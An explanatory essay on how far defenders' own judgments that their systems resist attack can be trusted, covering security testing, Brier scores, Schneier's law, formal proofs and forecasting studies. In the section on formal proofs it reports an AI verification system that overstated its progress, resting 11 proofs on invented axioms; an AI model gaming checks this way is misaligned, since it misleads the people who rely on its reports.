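# How reliable are defenders' own judgments that their systems resist attack?

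## What it means to judge that a system resists attack

Computer security is the work of stopping people from reading, changing, stealing or disabling what a computer system holds without permission. The people who do this work also have to judge how well their systems resist attack, and others rely on these judgments. For example, a bank may tell its regulator that its payment network would withstand a criminal gang, or an AI company may tell the public how well it guards its models. Most people who act on such statements cannot check them.

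A complete security claim is a statement that a named system resists a named kind of attacker for a stated purpose and period. Few claims are that complete. "We are secure" omits all these details, so two people can agree with it but mean quite different things.

### The parts of a security claim

Safes are a good example because the people who rate them have had to define what resisting attack means. The American safety-testing company UL (2009) sorts burglary-resistant safes into classes by the attack each must withstand. For class TL-15, two testers attack the door and front face with hammers, pry bars, drills and similar tools. They succeed if they open the door or cut a hole of six square inches within 15 minutes, according to *A TL Rated Safe Guide* by the manufacturer American Security Safes. The clock runs only while a tool is touching the safe, according to the retailer Safe and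 Vault Store.

A jeweller who says "my stock is secure" because the safe has a TL-15 label is relying on a narrow rating, which can be accurate even if a thief takes everything. The TL-15 test doesn't cover attacks on the back of the safe. UL has a separate class, TL-15X6, for attacks on the door and body together, and other classes for cutting torches and explosives. None of these ratings covers an employee who knows the combination. The attacker's goal matters too. A six-square-inch hole is too small for most hands, but a thief could get a loose diamond out through a smaller one, and an arsonist doesn't need a hole at all. Fifteen minutes of resistance to drilling also helps much less in an empty building over a holiday weekend than in a shop with an alarm.

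In computing the same parts are harder to see, especially the boundary of the system. *SoK* (2024), a survey of guarantees in software security, gives an example. Murray and co-authors proved mathematically that seL4, the small core of an operating system, lets information pass through its stored data only where its security policy permits. Spectre, a processor flaw that came to light five years later, let information leak in violation of the property they had proved. Their proof had assumed that the processor would behave correctly, so Spectre exposed no error in the mathematics.

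The period a claim covers is the part people most often leave out, and without it the claim can never be settled in the defender's favour. Herley (2016) points out in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that a successful attack shows that a system is insecure, but no observation shows that it is secure, because the attack may not have happened yet. Conversely, a warning such as "A six-character password will be guessed" can come true, but no length of use without incident refutes it. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, had himself used a six-letter lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, which doesn't refute the warning or show that the password was secure. Adding a date to either kind of claim makes it possible to find out whether it was right.

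Herley also distinguishes between saying that a bad outcome cannot happen and saying that it will not, which people confuse. A garden shed with no lock may go unrobbed for decades. Saying that a system resists attack is a claim about what would happen if an attacker tried, not a prediction that no one will try.

### What each kind of check observes

In 2008, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote its main guide for federal agencies on checking claims that a system resists attack. The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* divides the work into testing (interacting with the live system to see what it does), examination (studying its documents, settings and records) and interviews with staff. The familiar kinds of check combine these methods and differ in what the assessor gets to see.

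A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break in, with agreed limits on time, targets and methods. In *CHECK penetration testing*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says it expects testers to use the tools and techniques that an adversary might. The client observes whether these testers got in, from this starting point, in the time they had. The NIST requirement, reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8*, likewise ties the result to "specified constraints" of time, resources and skills. The starting point can be the open internet or a desk inside the building with an ordinary user's account. If one team tests from both, NIST recommends starting outside, so that the testers do not begin the outside test with knowledge that a real outsider would lack. A real intruder has no deadline, and how much testers find before theirs is an empirical question.

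A red team imitates a real attack on an organisation's people and procedures as well as its machines, often without warning the defenders. NIST's glossary entry *red team exercise* describes a simulated attempt to compromise the organisation's mission under real-world conditions. The NIST text that ATO Pathways reproduces includes deceptive emails, telephone calls and looking over someone's shoulder among the possible methods. Unlike an announced test, a covert one can show whether anybody notices the attack. NIST considers covert tests a better guide to everyday security because the administrators are not on their guard. But a covert team normally takes the easiest way in and is not asked to list the others, so when it succeeds, the owner learns of one weakness but little about the rest.

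A compliance audit compares a system with a list of requirements. NIST defines a control assessment broadly, as finding out whether the protective measures are correctly in place, work as intended and produce the desired result. Much depends on whether the auditor goes beyond the paperwork. NIST cautions that reviewing documents establishes only that the direction and guidance exist, not that anyone has implemented the controls properly. Still, an examiner can catch things that a penetration tester misses, such as a temporary firewall rule that nobody removed. NIST rates testing as less likely than examination to reveal weaknesses of policy and configuration.

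A self-assessment is a rating by the organisation that owns or runs the system, whatever method it uses. One company may rate itself after months of hostile testing, and another after a manager fills in a questionnaire from memory, which records only what the manager believes. An independent assessment is made by people who do not answer to the organisation they are rating, though they too may have seen only documents.

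### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Suppose a security manager puts the chance of a break-in this year at 10%, and a break-in follows. She may have judged badly or been unlucky. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, a study of national security officials, gives the example of a general who claims a 70% chance of winning a battle and then loses it. That one loss cannot show whether the estimate was sound, but we can take all the battles to which generals gave a 70% chance and check whether they won about seven in ten.

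Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies, so that things called 90% likely happen about 90% of the time. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't. A person can have either without the other. In a town where it rains three days in ten, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is well calibrated but doesn't distinguish rainy days from dry ones. The officials in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* were good at telling which statements were more likely to be true, but were far too confident about them.

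The usual way of putting both qualities into one number comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed squaring the gap between each forecast and what happened. In the form now common for yes-or-no events, the Brier score is

B = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the stated probability, oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and n is the number of forecasts. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Somebody who always says 50% scores 0.25, which makes a handy benchmark for knowing nothing. (Brier's own version added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately and so ran from 0 to 2. The ten forecasts in his worked example scored 0.19, or 0.095 on the modern scale.)

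The table applies the score to three invented assessors. Each states the probability that a test team will break into each of five systems, and the team then breaks into three of them.

| System | Did the testers get in? | Ana: probability (squared error) | Ben: probability (squared error) | Cleo: probability (squared error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | 5% (0.0025) | 60% (0.36) | 20% (0.04) |
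| B | No | 10% (0.01) | 60% (0.36) | 30% (0.09) |
| C | Yes | 20% (0.64) | 60% (0.16) | 70% (0.09) |
| D | Yes | 30% (0.49) | 60% (0.16) | 80% (0.04) |
| E | Yes | 40% (0.36) | 60% (0.16) | 90% (0.01) |
| Brier score | | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.05 |

Ana ranked the systems correctly, but she scores worse than someone who says 50% every time, because she expected about one break-in and there were three. Ben's 60% matches the overall rate exactly, but he cannot tell one system from another. Cleo ranks the systems as Ana does and gives sensible numbers. Somebody who knows Ana's habits can correct for them, whereas no adjustment of Ben's numbers will produce a ranking. Ana's list already shows which system to repair first, and raising all her numbers would bring her close to Cleo. Five cases are far too few, though, to properly measure anybody's calibration.

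The score also gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is q but announces p, her expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². The slope of that expression in p is 2(p − q), so her expected score is lowest, and therefore best, when she announces q. Brier had in mind forecasters who announced only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them.

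### Why security judgments are hard to score

Defenders often do not learn whether their systems resisted attack, whereas weather forecasters learn the next day whether it rained. Some researchers doubt that anyone can score defenders' forecasts at all. In *Bias and noise in security risk assessments*, de Wit, Pieters and van Gelder (2023) conclude that predictions of security risk are non-verifiable by nature. They argue that if an expert puts a risk at 15%, that figure may have been right whether or not the event happens. Only a long run of similar circumstances could show whether it was, and attacks vary so much that similar circumstances are hard to find. Their conclusion seems too strong, because checking an expert's calibration takes many forecasts with known outcomes, and those forecasts can concern a hundred quite different systems. The main difficulty is that defenders often do not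 learn the outcomes.

To begin with, breaches of any one system are rare, and a short clean record is weak evidence. Let p be the probability of a breach in any year, the same each year and independent of the years before. The chance of ten clean years in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰. To find the largest p that a clean decade does not rule out at the 95% level, set this chance equal to 0.05 and solve:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

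So ten years without a breach are compatible with a yearly breach probability of up to about 26%, even if every breach comes to light. Five clean years leave room for 45%. To get the limit down to 1% a defender would need about 300 clean years. Doctors know the problem from operations that have not yet harmed anyone, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* reminds surgeons of a shortcut, the "rule of three", which puts the upper limit at roughly 3/n after n uneventful cases. (For ten cases it gives 30%, a little high; it is meant for samples above about thirty.)

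The 26% is an upper limit, not a best guess. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using such limits to be safe can backfire in later decisions, and that it is better to start from whatever else one knows. Suppose, for illustration, that comparable firms suffer a breach in 2% of years, and that a defender gives this knowledge the weight of fifty years of observation. Ten years of her own without a breach then lower the estimate only from 2% to about 1.7%, so it still rests mostly on what she knows about other firms.

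The calculation also assumed that every breach comes to light, which is false. Mandiant, a Google-owned firm that investigates break-ins, reports in its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) that 52% of victims in its 2025 cases spotted the first evidence themselves, 34% heard from an outsider, and 14% heard from the attacker. The median intrusion went unnoticed for 14 days, but the median for espionage was 122 days, and cases involving a stealthy piece of malware called BRICKSTORM averaged 393 days. A defender who recorded "no breach" when scoring her forecast at the end of the year could therefore have had an intruder in the network the whole time. She can't always work it out afterwards, either. Many organisations keep their logs for 90 days, and Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, points out that this leaves them unable to see how a year-long intruder first got in.

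These figures cover only intrusions that somebody eventually discovered, so they don't measure the share that is never discovered. If defenders ever learn of only half their breaches, then by the calculation above, ten years with no *known* breach are compatible with a yearly breach probability of about 52%.

Attackers also choose their targets. High-technology companies made up 17% of the victims in Mandiant's 2025 investigations and financial firms 14.6%, by Kutscher's count, but this probably doesn't mean that technology companies have the weakest defences. They have things worth stealing, and perhaps they can more easily afford to hire Mandiant. Conversely, a clean record may mean that nobody tried. A system with no working defences and a 10% chance each year of attracting a capable attacker has a 35% chance of getting through a decade untouched. According to *Systematic reviews of adverse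 effects*, medical reviewers who read "no adverse effects" in a drug trial should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they followed and for how long. Someone reading a clean security record also has to ask whether anyone attacked the system, because, unlike patients who took a drug, it may never have been exposed.

Deliberate testing ensures that somebody has tried to break the system, and it produces results in weeks instead of decades. But when testers fail, a better or more patient attacker might have succeeded, so testing will tend to make defenders look more accurate than they are. The public record of breaches can make them look less accurate than they are, because uneventful years don't make the news. Neither source can establish that a system is secure, but over enough cases both can show how defenders' expectations compare with what happened. By that comparison,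 are defenders too confident, and do they at least rank systems correctly?

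## Three views of how far defenders' judgments can be trusted

Some people think that defenders know their own systems best and that others should generally believe them. Others would discount a defender's judgment until capable outsiders have attacked the system and failed. A third group doubts that anyone, inside or outside, can establish that a system resists attack. Few writers hold any of these views without qualification. Bruce Schneier, for example, is the cryptographer best known for demanding outside attacks, but he gives considerable weight to certain defenders' opinions.

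### Defenders know their own systems best

One argument for trusting defenders' judgments is that they know their systems better than outsiders do. A bank's security team knows which alarms work, which ones somebody muted because they kept going off, and which past break-ins nearly succeeded. An outsider with a few weeks and a summary document knows little of this.

Some of the knowledge may not be written down. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't say how they knew. By asking them about particular cases, researchers drew up a list of signs, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. If experienced administrators know their networks in this way, an auditor who reads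 only the documents misses some of the best evidence.

Inside knowledge can improve a forecast, but overconfidence can more than cancel the gain, as an example using the Brier score (lower is better) shows. Suppose that 20% of similar firms suffer a breach in a year. An outsider who knows only this rate gives every firm 20% and has an expected score of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Now suppose that insiders can tell whether their own firm belongs to the safer half, where the rate is 5%, or to the other half, where it is 35%. If they report those rates, their expected score is about 0.14. If they are overconfident and report a fifth of those rates, 1% and 7%, their expected score is about 0.18. They still rank the firms correctly, but anyone who needs a probability would do better to use the outsider's 20%.

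Kahneman and Klein give a reason to fear that kind of overconfidence. People's confidence often depends more on how consistent their information is than on how good it is, so flimsy, repetitive evidence can make them very sure. A security team has many documents that agree with one another, partly because the team wrote them itself, and its logs record only what someone thought to log.

Defenders also say they can't publish much of what they know. A bank that listed its muted alarms would help burglars, so the public has to take some statements on trust or do without them. Cryptographers have long been suspicious of this argument. Anderson (2001), in *Why Information Security is Hard*, notes that people have discussed the dangers of relying on an attacker's ignorance of a design since Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote about military ciphers in 1883. Schneier (1998), in his newsletter *Crypto-Gram*,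 advised designers to publish their ciphers, arguing that secrecy doesn't help protect a cipher once it is widely used.

That answer works well for designs, which attackers eventually obtain, but poorly for the current state of the alarms, which is worth keeping secret. Even then, a defender can withhold information from the public and still show it to an inspector who has promised confidentiality, so the need for secrecy alone can't justify asking people to rely on the defender's word.

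The remaining view is that people can learn to state useful probabilities. In *Calibrated Estimates*, a chapter of *How to Measure Anything in Cybersecurity Risk* (second edition, 2023), Douglas Hubbard, who writes about measurement, and Richard Seiersen, a corporate security specialist, observe that experts who readily rate a likelihood "medium" or "2" often balk at giving a percentage. Hubbard and Seiersen reply that researchers have measured how well people assign probabilities and found that most are bad at it, but that most can become very good with training.

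This supports trusting defenders' judgments only when they have trained and tracked their accuracy. According to a review in *Analytics* (2016) of the first edition of Hubbard and Seiersen's book, the two concluded from surveys that many decision-makers choose methods that make them feel more confident without improving their performance, and then fail to measure their forecasts.

It is also uncertain how far the training carries over. Trainees need questions whose answers they will soon learn, and they may never learn whether a foreign intelligence agency could get into the network. Kahneman and Klein call it "fractionated expertise" when professionals are skilled at some of their tasks but not others. For example, auditors who are expert with hard figures such as accounts receivable may be much worse at judging signs of fraud. Still, Hubbard and Seiersen mostly teach people how sure to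 sound when they don't know the answer, and that skill may well transfer better than knowledge of a subject.

### Discount the judgment until capable outsiders have attacked

Schneier wrote in 1998 that anyone, from a clueless amateur to the best cryptographer, can create an algorithm "that he himself can't break", but that it is hard to create one that nobody else can break after years of trying. The writer Cory Doctorow named this "Schneier's law" in 2004. Charles Babbage had already remarked in 1864 that many people with a slight knowledge of codebreaking felt sure they could devise a cipher that no one else could read. In *Schneier's Law* (2011), Schneier says that his own contribution, if any, was to extend an old idea from ciphers to security systems in general.

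The reasoning behind the law is that a designer repairs the flaws he can see, so those that remain are the ones he can't. He would therefore fail to break his own system whether it was strong or weak, so his failure is weak evidence that it is strong. Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP, recalls misjudging his own scheme in this way in a passage that a reader posted under Schneier's article. In college he invented a scheme that he thought would defeat any intelligence agency. Years later he found it in introductory textbooks, as a homework exercise in codebreaking.

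A designer's opinion can still be worth something. Schneier allows that even amateurs occasionally design strong ciphers, and he thinks it means something when one of the world's best cryptographers cannot break his own. His team spent over 1,000 hours analysing their cipher Twofish and broke simplified versions of it, and he credits the result to their experience of breaking other people's designs. He would ask anyone who vouches for a system what they have broken. So the law is a reason to discount a defender's judgment heavily when the defender has no record as an attacker, and less otherwise. A defender with such a record who also knows the system from the inside might even test it more harshly than any outsider, though that needs separate evidence.

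Surviving outside attacks is also imperfect evidence of security, because the outsiders may not have tried very hard. Good cryptographers are busy, and Schneier says they pick targets that are interesting or likely to produce a publishable result, so an obscure product can remain unbroken because nobody has looked at it. In *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis*, he describes an untrained client who insisted on designing his own algorithm. Schneier's firm broke it in a day, and when the client repaired it, the firm broke it again in two days. Schneier warns that surviving an initial review is no reason to trust an algorithm, though a design that had lasted a week might have looked respectable by comparison.

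#### One way in is enough

A second reason for doubting defenders is that they must close every route into a system, while an attacker needs only one. Anderson gives the example of a large program with a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. Paddy, who works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to break into a British Army computer, can do 1,000 hours of testing a year. Brian, who defends it, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and 10 million hours.

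In a year Paddy can expect to find 1,000,000 × 1,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 1 bug. Brian can expect to find about 10,000, which is 1% of the total, so the chance that he finds Paddy's bug is about 1%. (Anderson gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, but that would take ten times the hours he allows Brian. His argument works with either figure.) Paddy will probably still get in even if Brian truthfully reports that his team has fixed ten thousand bugs.

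Anderson considers what might reduce Paddy's advantage. If only 1% of the bugs matter for security, Paddy needs a hundred helpers, still far less effort than Brian is making. One repair might remove many bugs at once, as when a new compiler (the program that translates source code into a form a machine can run) eliminates a common kind of error. Or the designers could make the part of the system that security depends on so small that Brian can find all its bugs. Anderson thought software companies had little commercial reason to do this.

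The result also depends on how much testing there is. Let N be the number of bugs, T the average hours needed to find each one, and p and b the hours that Paddy and Brian spend. If Brian fixes everything he finds, the expected number of bugs that Paddy finds and Brian misses is

N × (1 − e^(−p/T)) × e^(−b/T)

With Anderson's figures this comes to about 1. If both men test a hundred times as much, it rises to about 37. If they test a thousand times as much, it falls to about 0.05, because Brian has by then found nearly everything. So the attacker has an advantage only while the defender is far from finding all the bugs. Philipp (2026) notes in *The Prover Is the Judge* that AI models can already discover exploitable flaws. This adds testing hours on both sides, which by this calculation could help either man. The calculation treats all bugs as equally hard to find, which probably overstates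 Paddy's advantage, because if some are much easier to find than others, both men will tend to find the same ones first.

Gaynor (2018), in *The worst truism in information security*, objects to the idea that a defender must be perfect. One flaw often isn't enough to get attackers what they want. If a program runs in a sandbox (an enclosure that limits what it can access), the attacker may need a second flaw to get out. Scrambled passwords are worth less to a thief than readable ones. With good monitoring, the intruder has to be perfect, since one mistake can alert the defenders. In Gaynor's view, defenders are winning as long as breaking in unnoticed costs more than the assets are worth.

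That seems right as an account of good defence, but it gives little reason to trust defenders' estimates of their own. They now have to judge how much time, money and effort an attack would take. They also have to anticipate who will attack, since a company that planned for teenagers with downloaded tools will be poorly protected against Russian military intelligence. Gaynor adds that developers tend to overestimate how hard their protections are to get around, and he recommends finding out with a red team instead of guessing.

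#### Who gains from reassurance

Defenders may have reasons not to tell the truth about their systems even when they know it. They also have little reason to find out how likely a loss is if someone else will bear it. Anderson describes an example of this second problem, which he attributes to complacency, in disputes over cash machine withdrawals. American banks had to prove that the customer was wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove that the bank was wrong, which was almost impossible, and banks there grew careless until waves of fraud hit them. American banks suffered much less fraud while spending less on security.

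Buyers who can't judge quality make this worse. Anderson borrows the economist George Akerlof's example of a used-car market with 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each. Buyers who can't tell them apart offer $2,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only bad cars remain on the market and the price falls to $1,000. Likewise, if customers can't check a claim about a security product, the seller of a weak product gains as much from making it as the seller of a strong one, so the claim carries no information. Anderson and Moore, in *The Economics of Information Security*, conclude that incentives are becoming as important as technical design in making systems dependable.

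An owner who would lose heavily from a breach, like the American banks, does have a reason to get the answer right, at least in private. Outside assessors can have poor incentives too. Under the old Orange Book standard, the US government evaluated products that it was going to rely on itself. Under the later Common Criteria, the vendor pays a commercial laboratory, and Anderson says this encouraged vendors to look for the most lenient one. He had been involved in about half a dozen disputed evaluations and found the system satisfactory in none of them. Whether assessors lose anything by being wrong therefore matters more than whether they work outside the company.

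#### Skill needs feedback

Kahneman and Klein wrote their paper to try to settle a disagreement. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that people's intuitions go wrong, and Klein had studied fire commanders whose intuitions were very good. They agreed that skilled intuition requires an environment regular enough to offer reliable cues and a chance to learn those cues from quick, clear feedback. Nurses and fire commanders have both, but people who pick individual stocks or forecast politics many years ahead do not, and experience may make them more confident without making them more accurate.

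Defenders often get poor feedback. In *The Cult of Schneier* (2009), Schneier writes that a surgeon knows something went wrong when a patient dies, whereas an engineer's insecure cryptosystem "works just fine" until someone takes the time to break it. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein cite an early twentieth-century doctor who was proud of sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands, and infected them. A security team whose sensors can't detect some kind of intrusion has a milder version of this problem, because every quiet month seems to confirm that the sensors work.

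This argument has limits. Kahneman and Klein are writing about intuition, and a team that spends months analysing a design doesn't rely on intuition alone. They also list poker and warfare as activities where skill is possible despite much uncertainty, so having an opponent doesn't rule out skill. And some security work gives excellent feedback, because someone who attacks a system usually learns quickly whether the attack worked. That may be why Schneier puts so much weight on experience of breaking things.

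Skilled and unskilled judgments feel the same to the person making them, which makes it hard for everyone else to know which to trust. A defender may be very good at predicting which fraudulent emails staff will click on and bad at predicting what a state agency could do, yet be equally sure about both. Kahneman and Klein both favour the "premortem" as one remedy. Team members imagine that their plan has already failed disastrously, spend two minutes writing down why, and then read out their reasons, starting with the leader. This lets people voice doubts they would otherwise suppress, but it doesn't supply the missing feedback on whether their predictions were right.

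### Nobody can establish that a system resists attack

The most thorough sceptics start from Herley's point that observation can show that a system is insecure but never that it is secure. His main conclusion, which concerns security advice, is that no evidence can refute a claim that a measure is necessary. For example, if an expert says that only passwords longer than twelve characters are secure, we could refute her only with a shorter password that we know nobody will ever guess. We can't find one, because a password that nobody has guessed so far might still be guessed later.

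So the list of precautions can grow with each new attack but never shrink. Herley's example is the rule that each account needs its own password. He reports that someone with a hundred accounts and reasonably random passwords would have to memorise the equivalent of the first 1,362 digits of pi to follow it.

He also rejects some obvious ways around his argument. We could define "secure" as meeting a list of goals, which we can check, but an attacker may do something that isn't on the list. We could define it to mean that nothing bad *can* happen, but we can't observe that either. Or we could claim only that a measure improves security. If the people who adopt it then fare no better than the rest, its supporters can still defend it by comparing it to lifeboats, which help passengers only if the ship sinks.

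This supports a general scepticism about defenders less than it may seem to. A defender who says "our measures are enough" is claiming that they are sufficient, and Herley says that a successful attack can refute such a claim. But no amount of survival can prove it. The same is true of general claims about bridges, although attackers, unlike wind, look for the weakest point.

#### Claims with limits

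The natural reply is to make a narrower claim. A reader commenting on Schneier's 2016 blog post *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* wrote that security is a matter of degree and that we have to ask "insecure to whom, your neighbor or the NSA?" Herley accepts much of this. He says people can make a claim testable by setting a date or by specifying the conditions under which we should see a difference. The conditions have to be definite, so "given a sufficiently motivated attacker" doesn't qualify, because someone can always say that a failed attacker lacked motivation.

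A hypothetical claim that would pass is that no team of four professional testers, given $200,000 and an ordinary employee's account, will read the payroll database between 1 March and 30 April. The company can test this by hiring three such teams. The claim is false if any of them reads the database. If none does, that is some evidence that similar teams would also fail.

Sceptics can answer that real attackers differ from hired testers and that the company will change its software after the test. Both points are fair, but generalising from any test involves such difficulties, and people who rate safes accept them. Claims about the most capable attackers over long periods are harder to test. Nobody can hire an intelligence agency to attack a system for ten years, so we have to extrapolate from weaker tests. The sceptics' case is much stronger for these claims than for claims about ordinary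 criminals.

#### What a formal proof covers

A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, not only the ones that testers tried. Böhme (2024), in *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*, explains that such a proof guarantees only that certain stated properties hold within a certain model of the system if certain assumptions are true. A flaw in the properties, the model or the assumptions can let an attacker in even when the proof is correct.

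Noninterference means that secrets have no effect on anything an attacker can see. *Formalization of Security* (Barthe, 2026) describes the usual way of proving it. Two states of the machine are equivalent if the attacker can't tell them apart. The proof shows that whenever two equivalent states each run for one more step, the resulting states are equivalent too. Applying this repeatedly shows that two runs that differ only in their secrets look the same to the attacker, however long they last.

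A security proof holds only against an attacker who can see no more than its model assumes. The team behind seL4, the operating-system core mentioned earlier, backed 8,700 lines of code with 200,000 lines of proof, but their model did not cover the small timing differences that the Spectre attack measured. Other proofs have failed because of their assumptions. Böhme cites a study of two processor designs that isolate sensitive programs and had security proofs. In that study, Bognar and colleagues identified nine assumptions and found a way to attack through each one.

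A proof can also establish the wrong thing. Philipp, who works at the German security firm secunet, had AI agents write security software and prove properties of it with a checking program, which confirmed all 49,280 statements it had to verify. One component implemented SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote machines. The agent had swapped two inputs in the formula for its encryption keys. The proofs succeeded and the opening exchange with another machine appeared to work, but the first encrypted message failed when Philipp tested the component against the standard software, OpenSSH. The proofs missed the mistake because nobody had specified the correct formula as a property to prove. For that component, they ruled out only errors such as overflows and reading outside a block of memory.

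Someone also has to check that a claimed proof is valid. Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, built an AI system to verify a cryptographic library that the messaging app Signal uses. An early version reported that it had dealt with 97.1% of the work. People who audited the result found that 11 of the proofs rested on axioms the AI had invented, 10 of them false for some inputs, and that 5 others had broken proofs elsewhere. After the team added automatic checks against such shortcuts, a later version completed the verification in 11.4 hours for $467, starting from human-written statements of what the library should do and a set of trusted facts. The library's developers had reported that their own proof took three people five months. At that price, many more defenders will be able to call their software "formally verified", and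 readers will need to ask exactly what they proved.

Proofs are still important because, within their limits, they exclude whole classes of error, which no finite amount of testing can do. Writing them also exposes real mistakes. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes a bug found while verifying a routine that produces random-looking data for new encryption standards. The routine returned some wrong bytes if a program asked for its output in several pieces. The library's own engineers had found the same bug independently by comparing the outputs of different implementations.

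Critics can also use a proof's assumptions to decide what to attack. If a proof assumes an attacker cannot do something, Herley notes, the first person to do it exposes the mistake. Böhme would routinely look for a way to defeat a system despite its guarantee, repair both the system and the method that missed the problem, and start again. This is close to what Schneier wants for ciphers. On this view, a guarantee becomes more credible as it survives attempts to break it.

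### Where the three views part

Much of this disagreement is about checkable facts, such as whether defenders' confidence matches how their systems fare under attack. If defenders know best, the probabilities they give for their systems resisting attack should be well calibrated, or should at least be higher for systems that hold than for those that fall. Kahneman and Klein's conditions suggest that defenders' judgments will fail this test wherever feedback is slow.

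Another test is to compare the scores organisations give themselves with an inspector's. An inspector who applies the same list of requirements should arrive at about the same score as a well-informed and honest owner. If incentives distort owners' scores, the inspector's should be lower, particularly where a contract depends on the result.

How much a clean result means also depends on what share of a system's flaws a competent test finds. If it finds nearly all of them, a clean result deserves a lot of weight, and Herley's point that it isn't proof will seldom matter in practice. But if two good teams testing the same system find mostly different flaws, as Anderson's model implies, a clean result from either means much less.

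Finally, a defender who attacks her own system using the source code and passwords may test it more strictly than any outsider could. But the blind spot that let her leave a flaw in the design may also keep her from finding it in the test, as one would expect from Schneier's law.

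## Whether security professionals' confidence matches what happens

The most direct way to check defenders' confidence would be to ask several hundred security chiefs how likely their firms are to suffer a breach next year, then compare their answers with what happens. No published study seems to have done this. Researchers have instead asked professionals about attacks in an exercise, flaws in widely used software, imaginary companies and world affairs. Some of these studies compare the answers with what happened, while others compare them only with other people's answers, which can show that some professionals are wrong but not which ones.

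### Estimates made before an attack exercise

The closest thing to a direct test was at Baltic Cyber Shield, an international exercise in which sixteen attackers tried to break into networks that six teams were defending. For *Expert Assessment on the Probability of Successful Remote Code Execution Attacks*, Holm, Sommestad and colleagues asked participants before the exercise how likely an attacker would be to run his own code on a machine in one of those networks. Fifteen people completed the questionnaire, apparently none of them from the attacking team.

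The respondents gave a probability for each of eight situations. The situations differed in whether the attacker already had a user's access to the targeted service, whether his ready-made tool exploited a severe or a moderate flaw, and whether the machine had non-executable memory, a common protection that stops a computer from running code placed where only data belongs. The respondents also rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5.

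| User access? | Flaw | Memory protection? | Average estimate | Standard deviation (points) | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Severe | Yes | 86% | 8 | 3.5 |
| Yes | Severe | No | 81% | 15 | 3.6 |
| Yes | Moderate | Yes | 75% | 12 | 3.4 |
| Yes | Moderate | No | 66% | 14 | 3.2 |
| No | Severe | Yes | 55% | 25 | 3.1 |
| No | Severe | No | 52% | 30 | 3.3 |
| No | Moderate | Yes | 43% | 22 | 3.1 |
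| No | Moderate | No | 44% | 29 | 3.3 |

The respondents disagreed about twice as much when the attacker lacked user access, but they were almost as confident. One expert's confidence would therefore have given little warning that a colleague's estimate might be very different. In three of the four comparisons, the respondents, on average, also gave attackers slightly better chances against protected machines than against unprotected ones. Those differences are small enough to be due to chance, and Holm and colleagues suggest that the protection does little without other defences.

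The same team then compared the estimates with the outcomes of the actual attacks. *Success Rate of Remote Code Execution Attacks* concludes that experts generally give "fairly inaccurate advice" on questions this broad. The respondents knew the networks, but fifteen people judging one exercise can't establish how accurate defenders are in general. Nor does their inaccuracy show that they were overconfident, since they could have expected too many attacks to succeed.

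A customer who can't test an expert's accuracy will probably look at experience or reputation. In *Indicators of expert judgement and their significance*, Holm, Sommestad and colleagues (2014) tested such substitutes using four surveys on different security topics, with 271 participants in all, comparing people's estimates with observations. Neither experience nor self-declared expertise correlated significantly with calibration, but agreement with the other experts did, with an average correlation of 0.41.

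That correlation of 0.41 is useful but modest. It accounts for about a sixth of the variation between people, and agreement will mislead whenever most experts share the same mistake. The surveys could also have missed a smaller benefit from experience. If the surveys were equally large, each had about 68 participants, and a correlation would have had to reach about 0.24 to count as significant. The earlier exercise suggests there may be such a benefit, because a prediction model built from the fifteen experts' answers seemed to improve when the researchers gave more weight to those with more expertise.

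### Forecasts of public security events

Public events are easier to score than breaches of private networks. *Previous Forecasts*, by magoo, lists the questions, outcomes and scores from a series of informal panels that magoo organised. One panel, of fifteen security professionals and a research scientist, gave a 1.64% chance that someone would discover a critical attack being used against Google's Chromium browser during September 2018. Nobody did, and the panel's score was 0.0003, which is almost perfect because lower scores are better. Another panel forecast whether a worm (a program that spreads by itself) would exploit the Log4j software flaw within 90 days. No evidence of one appeared, and the panel scored 0.86, worse than an even-odds forecast under either common version of the Brier score.

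The published average Brier score of 0.29 looks slightly worse than answering 50% every time, but it mixes different scales. The Chromium score uses one squared error, whereas the score for a similar Firefox forecast seems to add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", as Brier originally did. There also appears to be an error in the score for a panel that gave a 47% chance that a large American company would receive a heavy European privacy fine. According to the commentary, the closest fine was too small to count, yet the published score of 0.56 is what the panel would have received if a large enough fine had been issued. The correct score on the same scale is 0.44. A dozen questions scored this way are not enough to show whether security professionals are well calibrated.

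The White Hat Cyber Forecasting Tournament was larger, but it was open to the public. Brooks, Rosenzweig and Beck (2023) report in *Findings From the White Hat Cyber Forecasting Tournament* that 31 of the tournament's yes-or-no questions reached a definite answer, and that the answer to 30 of them was no. The crowd's forecast was on the right side of 50% for 28 of the 31, two fewer than someone would have got right by always answering no.

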